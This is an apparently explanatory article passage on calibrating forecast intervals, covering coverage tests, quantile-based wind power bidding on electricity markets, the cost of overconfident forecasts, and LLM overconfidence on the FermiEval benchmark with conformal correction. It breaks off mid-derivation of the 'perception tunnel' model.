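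Prediction intervals for wind power should vary in width. A turbine produces nothing in very light wind and cannot exceed its maximum in strong wind, so an error in the predicted wind speed matters most in between. The variation is only useful if it follows the real uncertainty, since widths chosen at random would also have a large standard deviation.

### How sure one can be of a coverage figure

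Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals will rarely cover exactly 90% of outcomes. With n independent cases and a true coverage of p, the standard error of observed coverage is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.9, this is 3 points with 100 cases and about 0.95 points with 1,000. Observed coverage will usually fall within two standard errors of the true value, so good 90% intervals can easily cover anywhere from 84% to 96% of outcomes over 100 cases, and from about 88% to 92% over 1,000. Coverage of 81% over 100 cases is three standard errors too low, and a calibrated forecaster would score that low or lower only about once in 200 sets of 100 cases.

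These figures assume that misses are independent, which is wrong for weather. If a storm arrives six hours late, the forecasts for all six hours may miss together. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, demonstrated the problem with almost 1,000 hours of wind speeds at Horns Rev, a Danish offshore wind farm. They used the distribution of those same wind speeds as the forecast for every hour, which guarantees perfect calibration over the period. The outcomes' positions within that distribution were still positively correlated over gaps of up to 24 hours.

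Correlation between hours reduces the amount of evidence in a record. If the correlation between one hour's hit or miss and the next hour's is ρ, and it is multiplied by ρ with each further hour, the variance of the coverage figure in a long record is about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the hours were independent. With ρ = 0.8 that factor is 9, so 1,000 hourly cases provide about as much evidence as 111 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.95 points to 2.8.

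Pinson and colleagues therefore proposed adding consistency bars to reliability diagrams. The tester generates many artificial records that are perfectly calibrated but have the same correlation over time as the real one, then calculates the share of outcomes below each quantile in every record. The bar for a quantile covers the middle 90% of those shares. If the share from the real record falls inside the bar, chance alone could explain its difference from the quantile's stated probability. In the researchers' simulations, bars built this way were considerably more accurate than bars that ignored the correlation.

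This also weakens the calibration ranking in the 2006 study, whose 8,760 hours of outcomes come from one year of weather. If each day counts as roughly one independent case, the standard error for the median is about 2.6 points, larger than any deviation in the diagram. Those deviations could have come from perfectly calibrated forecasts or from forecasts that were off by a few points. Comparisons between M1, M2 and M3 are somewhat more reliable because all three were tested on the same weather, but the difference between 0.46 and 0.69 is still weak evidence that M3 was better calibrated than M2.

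### Tests of coverage

Economists and bank regulators prefer a formal test to a visual check. Kupiec's test, from 1995, checks unconditional coverage, meaning whether the overall share of hits matches the nominal level. Baviera and Messuti (2020), in *Daily Middle-Term Probabilistic Forecasting of Power Consumption in North-East England*, give the formula. With q for the nominal level and π for the observed coverage, it is:

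LR = −2 ln [ (1 − q)^misses × q^hits / ((1 − π)^misses × π^hits) ]

The ratio compares the probability of the record under the nominal level with its probability under the observed coverage. For 81 hits in 100 with q = 0.9, LR is 7.3. If the coverage is right, LR should exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so these intervals fail the test.

Kupiec's test ignores the order of hits and misses. Suppose 90 of 100 daily intervals contain the outcome, but the ten misses come in two runs of five days. Coverage equals the nominal level, so LR is zero. But an operator who had just seen a miss should have expected another the next day. Christoffersen's 1998 test of conditional coverage is designed to detect such clustering. It estimates the hit rate separately for days after a hit and days after a miss, and checks whether both equal the nominal level. In this example the rates are 98% and 20%, and the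 test statistic is about 36, well above the 5% threshold of 5.99.

Published electricity price forecasts often fail these tests. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023) applied Kupiec's test to nine methods on two European power exchanges, testing each of the 24 hours separately. For seven of the nine, the 90% intervals failed at the 5% significance level in every hour on both exchanges. The most successful method's 90% intervals passed in 2 hours on one exchange and 11 on the other, while its 50% intervals passed in 21 and 22. Good calibration in the middle of the distribution therefore did not guarantee good calibration further out. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) applied Christoffersen's stricter test to forecasts of German day-ahead prices, and no method passed with either 50% or 80% intervals.

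Pinson and colleagues objected in 2007 to using such tests for wind power. Passing one doesn't establish good calibration, because the record may be too short. With 100 independent cases, intervals whose true coverage is 85% will pass Kupiec's test for 90% coverage about two times in three. The tests also assume independence, which is unreasonable for forecasts made many hours ahead. A forecaster at ten in the morning can't know that tonight's storm will be late, so the run of misses it causes isn't a sign of carelessness. Christoffersen's test suits forecasts made one step at a time, where the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

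### Right on average, wrong in the hours that matter

Intervals can have the right coverage overall and still fail in one kind of situation, as in the earlier example of populations and prices. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) found a severe case in British day-ahead power prices for 2025. The 90% intervals from a standard statistical benchmark contained the actual price in 89.3% of the year's 8,759 hours, but in only three (6%) of the 52 hours when the price went above £200 per MWh. Those 52 hours were 0.6% of the year, so even missing all of them would barely change the overall figure.

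Some of this failure comes from how the hours were chosen. Even an ideal 90% interval leaves about 5% of outcomes above its upper end, or some 440 hours a year, and the highest prices are especially likely to be among them. Nobody should expect 90% coverage in hours picked for their extreme prices, so comparing methods over the same hours gives better evidence. A quantile regression forest, which builds its quantiles from actual past prices in similar conditions, covered 71% of those hours with slightly narrower intervals on average (£36.6 against £37.4 per MWh), so most of the benchmark's misses were avoidable.

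The interval score differed clearly between the benchmark (71.2) and the forest (47.8) where coverage had not, because it accounts for how far outside the interval each outcome falls. The CRPS was less helpful because it slightly favored a neural network (5.59, against 5.85 for the forest) that covered only 12% of the hours above £200. Conformal adjustment shifted the network's bounds by the same amount in every hour of a day. This brought its overall coverage to 90.0%, but its coverage of those expensive hours to only 19%.

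A fairer check groups the forecasts by something known in advance. Pinson and colleagues did this in their 2007 report for Klim, a 21 MW wind farm in northern Denmark. They compared adapted resampling with a form of quantile regression over almost two years. The deviations averaged only 0.22 points for adapted resampling and 0.08 for quantile regression across all quantiles and horizons. They then sorted the forecasts into ten equal groups by predicted output. In the group with predictions between about 1.5% and 4.5% of capacity, deviations reached 16 points for adapted resampling and 10 for quantile regression.

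The grouping also helped explain why quantile regression scored better for 50% intervals, even though adapted resampling had looked both better calibrated and sharper. Average coverage and width can't settle such a comparison, because intervals may be too narrow in hours that are hard to forecast and too wide in easy ones. Quantile regression was better calibrated in seven of the ten groups.

The 16-point deviation at Klim did little harm, however. Predicted output in that group was below 1 MW, so a low quantile could be badly wrong in probability but only a fraction of a megawatt from the correct value. The two methods' scores for those quantiles were almost equal. In Britain, a trader who relied on the upper end of the benchmark's interval would have been wrong in nearly every one of the year's most expensive hours.

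## A wind farm's bids on the Dutch market

A forecast can score well and still be worth nothing to its user. *Trading Wind Generation from Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power* (Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis, 2007) measures that worth by simulating the sale of a 15 MW wind farm's output on the Dutch electricity market of 2002. The farm earned more when it used the forecast's uncertainty to choose how much power to sell, even though its sales then matched its output less closely.

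Dutch producers had to bid by 10:30 for every hour of the next day, using forecasts for 14 to 38 hours ahead. A producer sold the amount it had bid at the market price, known as the spot price. The grid operator then settled any difference between the amount sold and the amount produced, usually paying less than the spot price for a surplus and charging more for a shortage. In their 2006 study of the same market, Pinson and colleagues report average losses in 2002 of €10.93 per megawatt-hour (MWh) of surplus and €4.03 per MWh of shortage. The average spot price was €29.99 per MWh.

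### Why the best bid is a quantile

Suppose the farm sells x MWh for a given hour and then produces y. Write p for the spot price, s for the loss per MWh of surplus and h for the loss per MWh of shortage. The farm's revenue is:

with a surplus: p × x + (p − s)(y − x) = p × y − s(y − x)

with a shortage: p × x − (p + h)(x − y) = p × y − h(x − y)

Both lines start with p × y, which is what the farm would earn with a perfect forecast. The bid doesn't affect that term, so the farm only has to minimize the expected value of the rest:

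C(x) = s ∫ (y − x) f(y) dy over outputs above x, plus h ∫ (x − y) f(y) dy over outputs below x

Here f and F are the density and the cumulative probability of the output. The expression has the same form as the expected pinball loss, with s in place of τ and h in place of 1 − τ, so the same calculation gives the minimum. The derivative is

C′(x) = −s(1 − F(x)) + h F(x)

which is zero when

F(x) = s / (s + h)

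The best bid is the quantile whose level equals the surplus cost divided by the sum of the two costs. For 2002 that is 10.93 / 14.96, or about 0.73, so the farm should sell the amount that its output has a 73% chance of falling below.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing the day's demand. If each missed sale loses €3 of profit and each unsold copy loses €1, the seller should order the 0.75 quantile of demand. Pinson (2013), in *Wind Energy*, credits John Bremnes with first applying the solution to wind power bids, in 2004.

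A hypothetical farm illustrates the rule. Its output in a given hour is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 MWh. If it sells 5 MWh, the average surplus and the average shortage are both 1.25 MWh (counting hours without one as zero), and the expected cost is 1.25 × 14.96 = €18.70. If it sells 7.3 MWh, the average surplus falls to 0.36 MWh and the average shortage rises to 2.66 MWh, for an expected cost of €14.72. Selling the larger amount therefore reduces the expected cost by 21%, even though it increases the average total imbalance by 21%.

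### What the bids earned

Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis compared four ways of choosing the bids. The simplest was persistence, which assumes that output will stay at its latest measured level. The second used single-value forecasts from a forecasting system. The other two used quantiles, at levels set by the average costs for the whole year or for each quarter.

| Bids | Share of perfect-forecast revenue | Share lost to imbalance costs |
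|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 79.1% | 20.9% |
| Single-value forecast | 86.99% | 13.01% |
| Quantile, yearly average costs | 89.14% | 10.86% |
| Quantile, quarterly average costs | 92.1% | 7.9% |

Replacing persistence with a real forecast gained 7.9 points, and using the uncertainty around that forecast gained up to 5.1 more. Switching from single-value bids to quarterly quantile bids raised the energy in imbalance from 40.55% to 55.46% of production but cut the cost of that imbalance by 39%.

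The 2006 study shows that the extra imbalance came from shortages, which cost the farm less per unit than surpluses. With one of the study's three sets of forecasts, quantile bids raised shortages from 23.5% of production to 45.8% and cut surpluses from 24.0% to 15.7%.

The quarterly bids did so much better than the yearly ones because the costs changed a lot during 2002. The table below applies the quarterly averages from the 2006 study to the invented farm, whose output is spread evenly between 0 and 10 MWh. The last three columns are expected costs in euros per hour.

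| Quarter | Surplus cost (€/MWh) | Shortage cost (€/MWh) | Best level | Selling 5 MWh | Selling 7.3 MWh | Selling the best quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.22 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 20.7 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 11.13 | 1.34 | 0.89 | 15.6 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 8.51 | 8.22 | 0.51 | 20.9 | 25.0 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 7.61 | 6.97 | 0.52 | 18.2 | 21.3 | 18.2 |
| Average | | | | 18.9 | 15.2 | 11.7 |

For the invented farm, the yearly level of 0.73 cuts costs by 19% and the quarterly levels cut them by 38%, compared with 17% and 39% in the real simulation. The invented farm forecasts the same flat distribution every hour, yet its percentage savings are about the same as those of a farm with a real forecasting system, which suggests that the savings depended mostly on knowing the costs. All of the invented farm's savings come from the first half of the year. In the second half the two costs were nearly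 equal, so the best quantile was close to the median, and bidding the 0.73 quantile was worse than ignoring the uncertainty.

### Quality and value

Forecasters distinguish between a forecast's quality, which is its statistical performance, and its value, which is the benefit to someone who uses it. The meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced the distinction for weather forecasts. For the wind farm, one particular measure of quality coincides with value. Dividing the farm's imbalance cost by s + h gives the pinball loss of its bid at the level s / (s + h), so

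imbalance cost = (s + h) × pinball loss at the level s / (s + h)

As long as the two costs stay fixed, a forecaster who lowers the pinball loss at 0.73 by 10% also lowers this farm's imbalance costs by 10%. Losses at other levels don't affect those costs. The 2014 competition averaged the loss over 99 quantiles, which would suit a group of users whose best levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1 but is only a rough guide for any one of them.

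Of the three sets of forecasts in the 2006 study, the one with the best calibration and the best score also earned the most. The other two earned almost the same amount as each other; one had better calibration and the other a slightly better score. Revenue differed less among the three sets when the researchers bid quantiles than when they bid the single values.

*The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, live contest in which teams forecast and sold the output of 3.6 GW of British wind and solar capacity every day for three months. Sixty-six teams took part and 24 finished. Among the teams with reasonably good forecasts, each 1 MWh reduction in average pinball loss was associated with about £180,000 more revenue (95% confidence interval £110,000 to £250,000). The best team's loss was 22.18 MWh and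 its revenue was about £88.8 million.

So better forecasts tended to earn more, but trading decisions also mattered. Three teams earned over £500,000 more by departing from their median forecasts than they would have by bidding them. Browell and colleagues equate that gain to a forecast improvement of more than 10%. Other teams lost money by doing the same. The team Rnt came second in trading while mostly bidding its median forecast. It used its own AI weather model, and Browell and colleagues suggest that its errors were less correlated with the rest of the market's errors, which influence imbalance prices. A pinball score doesn't measure that advantage, because it compares a forecast only with the outcome.

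### What overconfidence costs

The quantile rule assumes the stated distribution is correct. If the forecaster is overconfident, the user will prepare for too narrow a range, and the resulting loss depends heavily on how unequal the costs are.

Suppose a company has to buy electricity for tomorrow. Its demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 MWh and a standard deviation of 20, but the forecaster states a standard deviation of 10. Each missing MWh costs €9 and each unused MWh costs €1. Because a shortage costs more than a surplus, the company should buy the quantile of demand at 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. That is 125.6 MWh with the true standard deviation, but the company will buy 112.8 if it relies on the forecast.

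To find the expected cost of buying q, let z = (q − 100) / 20, and write φ and Φ for the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Then

average shortage = 20 × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

average excess = 20 × [φ(z) + z Φ(z)]

Buying 125.6 MWh gives an average shortage of 0.95 MWh and an average excess of 26.6, so the expected cost is 9 × 0.95 + 26.6, or about €35. Buying 112.8 gives 3.16 and 16.0, and an expected cost of about €44. The same calculation for other costs gives:

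| Cost of a missing MWh : an unused MWh | Level needed | Best purchase | Purchase from the overconfident forecast | Lowest expected cost | Expected cost with the overconfident forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | €16 | €16 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.9 | 125.6 | 112.8 | €35 | €44 |
| 99 : 1 | 0.99 | 146.5 | 123.3 | €53 | €144 |

When the two errors cost the same, the company buys the median, which the forecaster got right, so the overconfidence adds no cost. At a ratio of 9 to 1, it raises the cost by 26%. At 99 to 1, the company means to run short 1% of the time but runs short 12% of the time, and its cost is 2.7 times as high. At the Dutch market's yearly ratio of 2.7 to 1, the overconfidence would add only about 5%, so a forecaster that is good enough for a wind power trader can still be dangerous for a hospital planning its backup supply.

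Widening a range without evidence that it is too narrow makes sense only when errors have very unequal costs. A forecaster who states a standard deviation of 40 when the truth is 20 also costs the company about €52 at 9 to 1, which is more than the overconfident forecaster costs, and about €93 at 99 to 1, which is less.

However, the forecaster at 9 to 1 can remove more than three-quarters of the extra cost by correcting half of the error in the spread. Stating a standard deviation of 15 instead of 10 reduces the extra cost from €9.30 to €2.10. *The overconfident newsvendor* (2017) shows that, in general, the error in the order grows in proportion to the overconfidence, while the cost grows faster.

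People make this mistake even without a forecaster. In laboratory versions of the newsvendor problem, they tend to order too little when the best order is high and too much when it is low. Ren and Croson (2013), in *Overconfidence in Newsvendor Orders*, measured how precise participants believed their estimates to be. Participants' overconfidence in that precision explained almost a third of the ordering error.

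For someone who asks an AI system for a range, it follows that a standard 90% interval is often the wrong thing to request. A user with costs of 9 to 1 needs the 0.9 quantile, which lies inside that interval, and one with costs of 99 to 1 needs the 0.99 quantile, which lies outside it. It is better to work out the level first and ask for that quantile, then check how often outcomes have exceeded the system's past quantiles at that level. (For yes-or-no decisions, the same weighing of costs gives a probability threshold.)

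### Costs that nobody knows in advance

The quantile bids of 2007 had an unfair advantage because they used the actual average costs of the year or quarter, which no bidder could have known beforehand. Zugno, Jónsson and Pinson (2013), in *Trading wind energy on the basis of probabilistic forecasts*, replaced those averages with hourly forecasts of the costs and simulated ten months of 2008 in eastern Denmark. Under the slightly different rules there, a producer paid for an imbalance only if it was in the same direction as the whole system's, so the costs depended on the direction of the system's imbalance.

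| Bids | Imbalance cost (€ per MW of capacity) | Reduction | Total imbalance (hours of full output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-value forecast | 4,077 | | 485 |
| Best quantile | 3,623 | 11% | 1,272 |
| Best quantile, at most 10% from the single-value forecast | 3,460 | 15% | 491 |
| Best quantile, at most 20% from the single-value forecast | 3,108 | 24% | 526 |

The theoretically best bid did worse than versions of it that stayed close to the single-value forecast. Zugno and colleagues attribute this to forecast errors. When the cost forecast strongly favored one direction, the formula gave a level near 0 or 1, so the farm sold almost nothing or almost its full capacity. If the system then went out of balance the other way, the farm paid for a very large imbalance. A few such hours caused steep drops in its cumulative revenue.

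Even these savings are probably overestimated. For lack of data, the simulation used one-hour-ahead forecasts of the system's direction, although the farm had to bid the day before. The savings are also small compared with total revenue. Bidding the single-value forecast earned 95.9% of what a perfect forecast would have, and the best strategy in the table earned 96.8%.

Pinson (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Trading Strategies for Renewable Energy Producers*, builds this caution into the formula. The bidder assumes that the true level lies in a band around the estimate, and picks the bid with the lowest expected cost under the worst level in that band. This moves the bid toward the expected output, where average surpluses and shortages are equal, so a mistake about which costs more does no harm. If the band runs from 0.58 to 0.88, the invented farm with output between 0 and 10 MWh sells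 5.8 MWh instead of 7.3. If the band includes 0.5, it sells 5.

Pinson tested the method on 600 days of French data, estimating the costs from the previous 90 days. A perfect forecast would have earned €31.63 per MWh. Ordinary quantile bids earned €29.25 and cautious bids earned up to €29.36, which closed 4.6% of the gap to a perfect forecast. The gain is modest, but it doesn't require better forecasts, and Pinson puts it at nearly €40,000 a year for a 100 MW wind farm.

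Using average costs is also a problem, because the derivation treats the farm's output as independent of the costs. When the wind is stronger than forecast across a whole region, most wind farms have a surplus at once, and a surplus is then likely to be expensive. In that case, s should be the average surplus cost in hours when this farm has a surplus, and h should be the average shortage cost in hours when it has a shortage. Pinson considers independence reasonable for a single farm, since many other things also put the system out of balance. Zugno and colleagues are more doubtful about it in small power systems.

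### Traders who move the price

The rule also depends on how the market charges for imbalances. Most electricity markets have moved to a single imbalance price, Pinson reports, which applies to surpluses and shortages alike. With b for that price, the farm's revenue is

p × x + b(y − x) = b × y + (p − b) × x

This is a straight line in x, so the farm should sell its full capacity if it expects b to be below p, and nothing if it expects b to be above p. Its forecast of output doesn't affect the decision, however good it is.

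Such bids make sense only for a trader too small to affect the price. The 2024 competition's portfolio was large enough to do so, so its organizers lowered the imbalance price by £0.07 per MWh for every MWh of a team's surplus and raised it by the same amount for every MWh of shortage. Revenue for each half-hour was then

R = p × x + (y − x)(b − 0.07(y − x))

Setting the derivative of expected revenue to zero gives

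best bid = expected output − (expected b − expected p) / 0.14

If a team expected the imbalance price to be £7 below the day-ahead price, it should have sold 50 MWh more than its expected output. The bid now depends on the mean of the output rather than its quantiles. The cost of a forecasting error now grows with its square, so squared error, rather than pinball loss, matches this user's cost. *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025) describes a competition entry that, for this reason, used a separate forecasting model for trading, trained with squared error instead of pinball loss.

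Knowing prices would also have been worth more to these traders than forecasting output better. According to Browell and colleagues, bidding a perfect forecast of output would have earned £92.0 million, £3.2 million more than the winning team earned. Perfect decisions, which require knowing the prices as well, would have earned £105.2 million.

A rule that works for one small trader can also fail once many adopt it. In the Danish simulation, the unrestricted quantile bids produced 2.6 times as much imbalance as the single-value forecasts. Zugno and colleagues warn that if such bids became common, they could change the imbalance prices, reverse the direction of the system's imbalance and possibly destabilize the grid.

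### Guarding against the worst case

The quantile rule maximizes average revenue, which suits a wind farm that bids thousands of times a year and can absorb the loss from a bad hour. Teams in the 2024 competition chose different levels of risk. In the worst 5% of half-hours, the winning team lost £4,547 on average, while a reference team entered by the organizers lost £3,431 and still finished among the top ten in revenue.

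A minimax choice goes further and ignores averages. It picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose a bidder trusts only that output will be between zero and the farm's capacity K. The worst surplus costs s(K − x) and the worst shortage costs h × x. Raising the bid lowers the first amount and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

x = K × s / (s + h)

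The bid is now the same ratio multiplied by the capacity, rather than the forecast quantile at that ratio. Pinson's paper on robust bidding derives this bid for the limiting case in which the bidder has no trust in the output forecast. The quantile rule also gives this bid when every output is equally likely.

Under the minimax rule, at the average Dutch costs of 2002, the 15 MW farm would sell 11 MWh every hour, whatever the weather. Its loss could never exceed about €44 an hour, compared with €164 if it sold nothing and then ran at full output. But on a calm day with an output of 1 MWh an hour, it would lose about €40 every hour, which is a high price for protection against a €164 loss that wouldn't ruin its owner.

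Ruinous losses are different because later gains can't make up for them. A strategy with a 2% chance each year of bankrupting its user has a 45% chance of doing so within 30 years, however well it pays in the meantime. Minimax isn't necessary if the user can put a figure on the ruinous loss and trusts the forecast's tails, because the quantile rule can then handle it with a cost ratio of 99 to 1 or higher. The case for minimax is strongest when the loss would be irrecoverable, the record is too short to check the extreme quantiles, and the protection is affordable.

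A user can also combine the two approaches by excluding every action whose worst outcome would be ruinous, then choosing the remaining action with the lowest expected cost. If the 15 MW farm couldn't survive losing more than €100 in an hour, it would have to sell at least 5.9 MWh. On the calm day it would lose about €20 an hour, half as much as under minimax.

The worst case has to come from something more reliable than the forecast, such as the capacity of a turbine or a contract that caps a liability. In the electricity-buying example, the overconfident forecaster's 90% interval runs from 84 to 116 MWh but contains demand only 59% of the time. With costs of 9 to 1, a company that guards against the worst case within that interval will buy 113 MWh, almost exactly the amount it would buy by applying the quantile rule to the same forecast.

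## FermiEval and intervals that miss too often

Real language models make the same mistake as the fictional overconfident forecaster in the electricity-buying example. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked three small models for 99% intervals, and the intervals contained the right answer only about 65% of the time. Their test, FermiEval, uses Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of something few people have measured, such as the weight of all the ants on Earth. The physicist Enrico Fermi was known for answering such questions from a few everyday facts.

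### A thousand estimation questions

The questions come from Science Olympiad, a competition for American school students. The answer key gives each answer only as a power of ten. The answer for the ants is 11, meaning about 10^11 pounds, and the answer for the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania is 13. Epstein and colleagues kept questions with answers between 10^−100 and 10^100 and split them into training and test sets of 500 each.

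FermiEval tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all cheap models well behind the best of 2025. Each model had to give two whole numbers, L and U, such that the range from 10^L to 10^U was a 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% confidence interval. Replies had to stay under 256 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences may be chance. Well-calibrated 99% intervals should miss a tenth as often as 90% intervals and, if the uncertainty follows a bell curve, be 57% wider. GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals missed about as often as its 90% intervals, so asking for more certainty can't have widened them much.

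Some of the misses may come from errors in the answer key, since the official answers are estimates too. Such errors matter most at the highest confidence levels. If the key were wrong on 3% of questions, even a perfect forecaster's 99% intervals would probably contain the official answer less than 99% of the time. But the intervals missed on more than a third of the questions, and errors in the key are unlikely to explain that many misses.

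People do worse on similar tasks. In the experiment behind *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants' 90% ranges contained the true value only about 30% to 35% of the time, though the questions were different from FermiEval's.

Newer models also give intervals that are too narrow. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, 2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions about population statistics. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better (42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, against 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5). However, more reasoning effort widened the intervals without significantly raising coverage.

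The wording of the questions may explain part of this very low coverage. One question asked what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious, and requested "a 95% confidence interval". A statistician could take that to mean the sampling error of a survey, which is small when many people respond, rather than the model's uncertainty about its own estimate. Other tests found higher coverage, but it was still below the stated level. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), the best model's 90% intervals contained the true value 79% of the time. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis, every model's 95% intervals did so less than 95% of the time.

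### Widening intervals by a learned amount

A tester who has a record of past answers can use it to correct new intervals. Epstein and colleagues did this with split conformal adjustment, which learns a correction from one set of questions and applies it to others. For each past question with interval L to U and answer y, the tester computes

s = max(L − y, y − U)

This is how far the answer fell outside the interval, and it is zero or negative if the answer was inside. With n past questions and a target coverage of 1 − α, the tester sorts the values of s from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

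k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

Call this value q. The adjusted interval for a new question runs from L − q to U + q.

Suppose a model gives 80% intervals for ten past questions, with everything in powers of ten:

| Question | Subject | Interval | Answer | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Household | 3 to 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | Household | 6 to 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | Household | 2 to 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | Household | 1 to 2 | 2 | 0 |
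| 5 | Household | 5 to 8 | 6 | −1 |
| 6 | Household | 7 to 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 7 | Astronomy | 12 to 14 | 11 | 1 |
| 8 | Astronomy | 20 to 22 | 23 | 1 |
| 9 | Astronomy | 15 to 17 | 19 | 2 |
| 10 | Astronomy | 24 to 25 | 28 | 3 |

Only six of the ten intervals contain the answer. For 80% coverage, k is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, rounded up to 9. In order, the values of s are −1, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the ninth is 2. The tester extends every new interval by 2 at each end, so an interval from 4 to 6 becomes 2 to 8.

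This works if the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all eleven questions could equally well have come in any order. The new question's s is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to eleventh. With probability 9/11, or 82%, it is among the lowest nine. In that case it is no greater than the ninth of the old values, so the adjusted interval contains the answer. (Ties can only raise the probability.) The same argument works for any n and gives the guarantee:

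probability that the adjusted interval contains the answer ≥ 1 − α

Even a model that knows nothing about the subject is guaranteed to reach the target, but its intervals will be very wide.

Higher coverage levels require more past questions. For 95% coverage with ten questions, k is 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, which rounds up to 11, but there are only ten values. The minimum is 9 questions for 90% coverage, 19 for 95%, 99 for 99% and 499 for 99.8%. If Epstein and colleagues used all 500 training questions, their correction was the worst miss at 99.8% and the fifth worst at 99%. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 past answers for each model and subject, but the 95% intervals they were correcting need at least 19.

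The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of past questions that the tester might have drawn. With ten questions and an 80% target, the true coverage after adjustment typically differs from that average by about 11 points. With 500 questions and a 99% target, it typically differs by less than half a point.

Exchangeability fails if users start asking about other subjects or the developer updates the model, and a new prompt can also break it. Kim and Kang found that the surrounding text changes a model's measured confidence, and advise checking confidence scores under the prompt people will actually use. A correction learned from past misses should be checked under that prompt too.

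Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies to the whole mix of questions, not to each kind. In the table, the household intervals already contained all six answers, so the correction makes them four powers of ten wider for no benefit. The astronomy intervals would still miss one answer in four. Someone who asks only about astronomy therefore can't rely on 80% coverage, just as conformal adjustment of the British electricity price forecasts did little for the most expensive hours. Learning a separate correction for each subject solves the problem if each subject has enough past questions and the user knows a new question's subject in advance.

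Hobor and colleagues calibrated each of their four datasets separately. They also scaled the correction to the width of each interval, because their questions ranged from percentages to salaries. They measured the error in each of the model's best estimates as a multiple of the stated width, then set each new interval to reach q widths on either side of the estimate. This brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and dataset. The value of q was usually between 2 and 5, so the adjusted intervals were about four to ten times as wide as the originals. (The paper says two to five times, but the correction applies on both sides.) They warn that a correction may not carry over to subgroups that were not calibrated separately. Scaling would also fail for some FermiEval answers, because the prompt called for the same number for L and U when a model was sure enough of one power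 of ten. Those intervals have zero width, so multiplying cannot widen them.

### The scores before and after

After conformal adjustment, all three models in FermiEval came close to the nominal coverage at every level. Their interval scores, where lower is better, also improved:

| Nominal level | GPT-4o-mini | Adjusted | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Adjusted | Grok | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
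| 90% | 27.9 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 23.3 |
| 95% | 55.6 | 42.7 | 63.7 | 43.6 | 59.3 | 42.6 |
| 99% | 237.6 | 109.0 | 321.9 | 122.2 | 318.6 | 125.3 |

Averaged over the models, the interval score fell by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. The improvement is largest at 99% because the score multiplies the size of each miss by 200 at that level, compared with 20 at 90%.

With their unadjusted 99% intervals, all three models scored worse than if they had answered every question with the range from 10^−100 to 10^100. That range contains every answer in the dataset and is 200 powers of ten wide, so it would have scored 200. GPT-4o-mini's score of 237.6 means that, unless its intervals were extremely wide, the answers it missed were on average about three powers of ten (a factor of 1,000) outside them. A few enormous misses may account for much of that average.

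The adjusted scores are still poor. A forecaster whose intervals never missed but spanned 109 powers of ten would score 109. The correction widened the intervals to reflect how little the models knew, but it couldn't improve the estimates.

Epstein and colleagues also built intervals for GPT-4o-mini from token probabilities. They had the model answer with a single whole number and looked at the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They then collected numbers, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities added up to the target level, and used the smallest and largest as the ends of the interval.

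| Nominal level | Coverage, stated intervals | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated intervals | Score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

At 90%, coverage rose by 22 points but the score got worse, probably because the interval has to reach the most distant number collected, so one stray guess can widen it a lot. The intervals must have widened by more than five powers of ten on average, unless the remaining misses were much larger than before. At 99%, the penalty for a miss is ten times as large, so the score improved despite the extra width. Conformal adjustment still scored far better at every level, but unlike the basic token method, it needs past questions with known answers.

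### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose that coverage barely changes with the nominal level because a language model uses only part of its own uncertainty. In their account, everything the model has learned implies some distribution F for the answer. Each time someone asks, the model uses only a randomly positioned slice of F, containing a share β of the probability, and treats that slice as the whole distribution. They call this a perception tunnel.

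A 90% interval taken from the slice leaves out 5% of the slice at each end, so it contains 90% of β. In general, if the slice starts at cumulative probability I, the interval runs from I + αβ/2 to I + β − αβ/2, and therefore

coverage = β × (1 − α)

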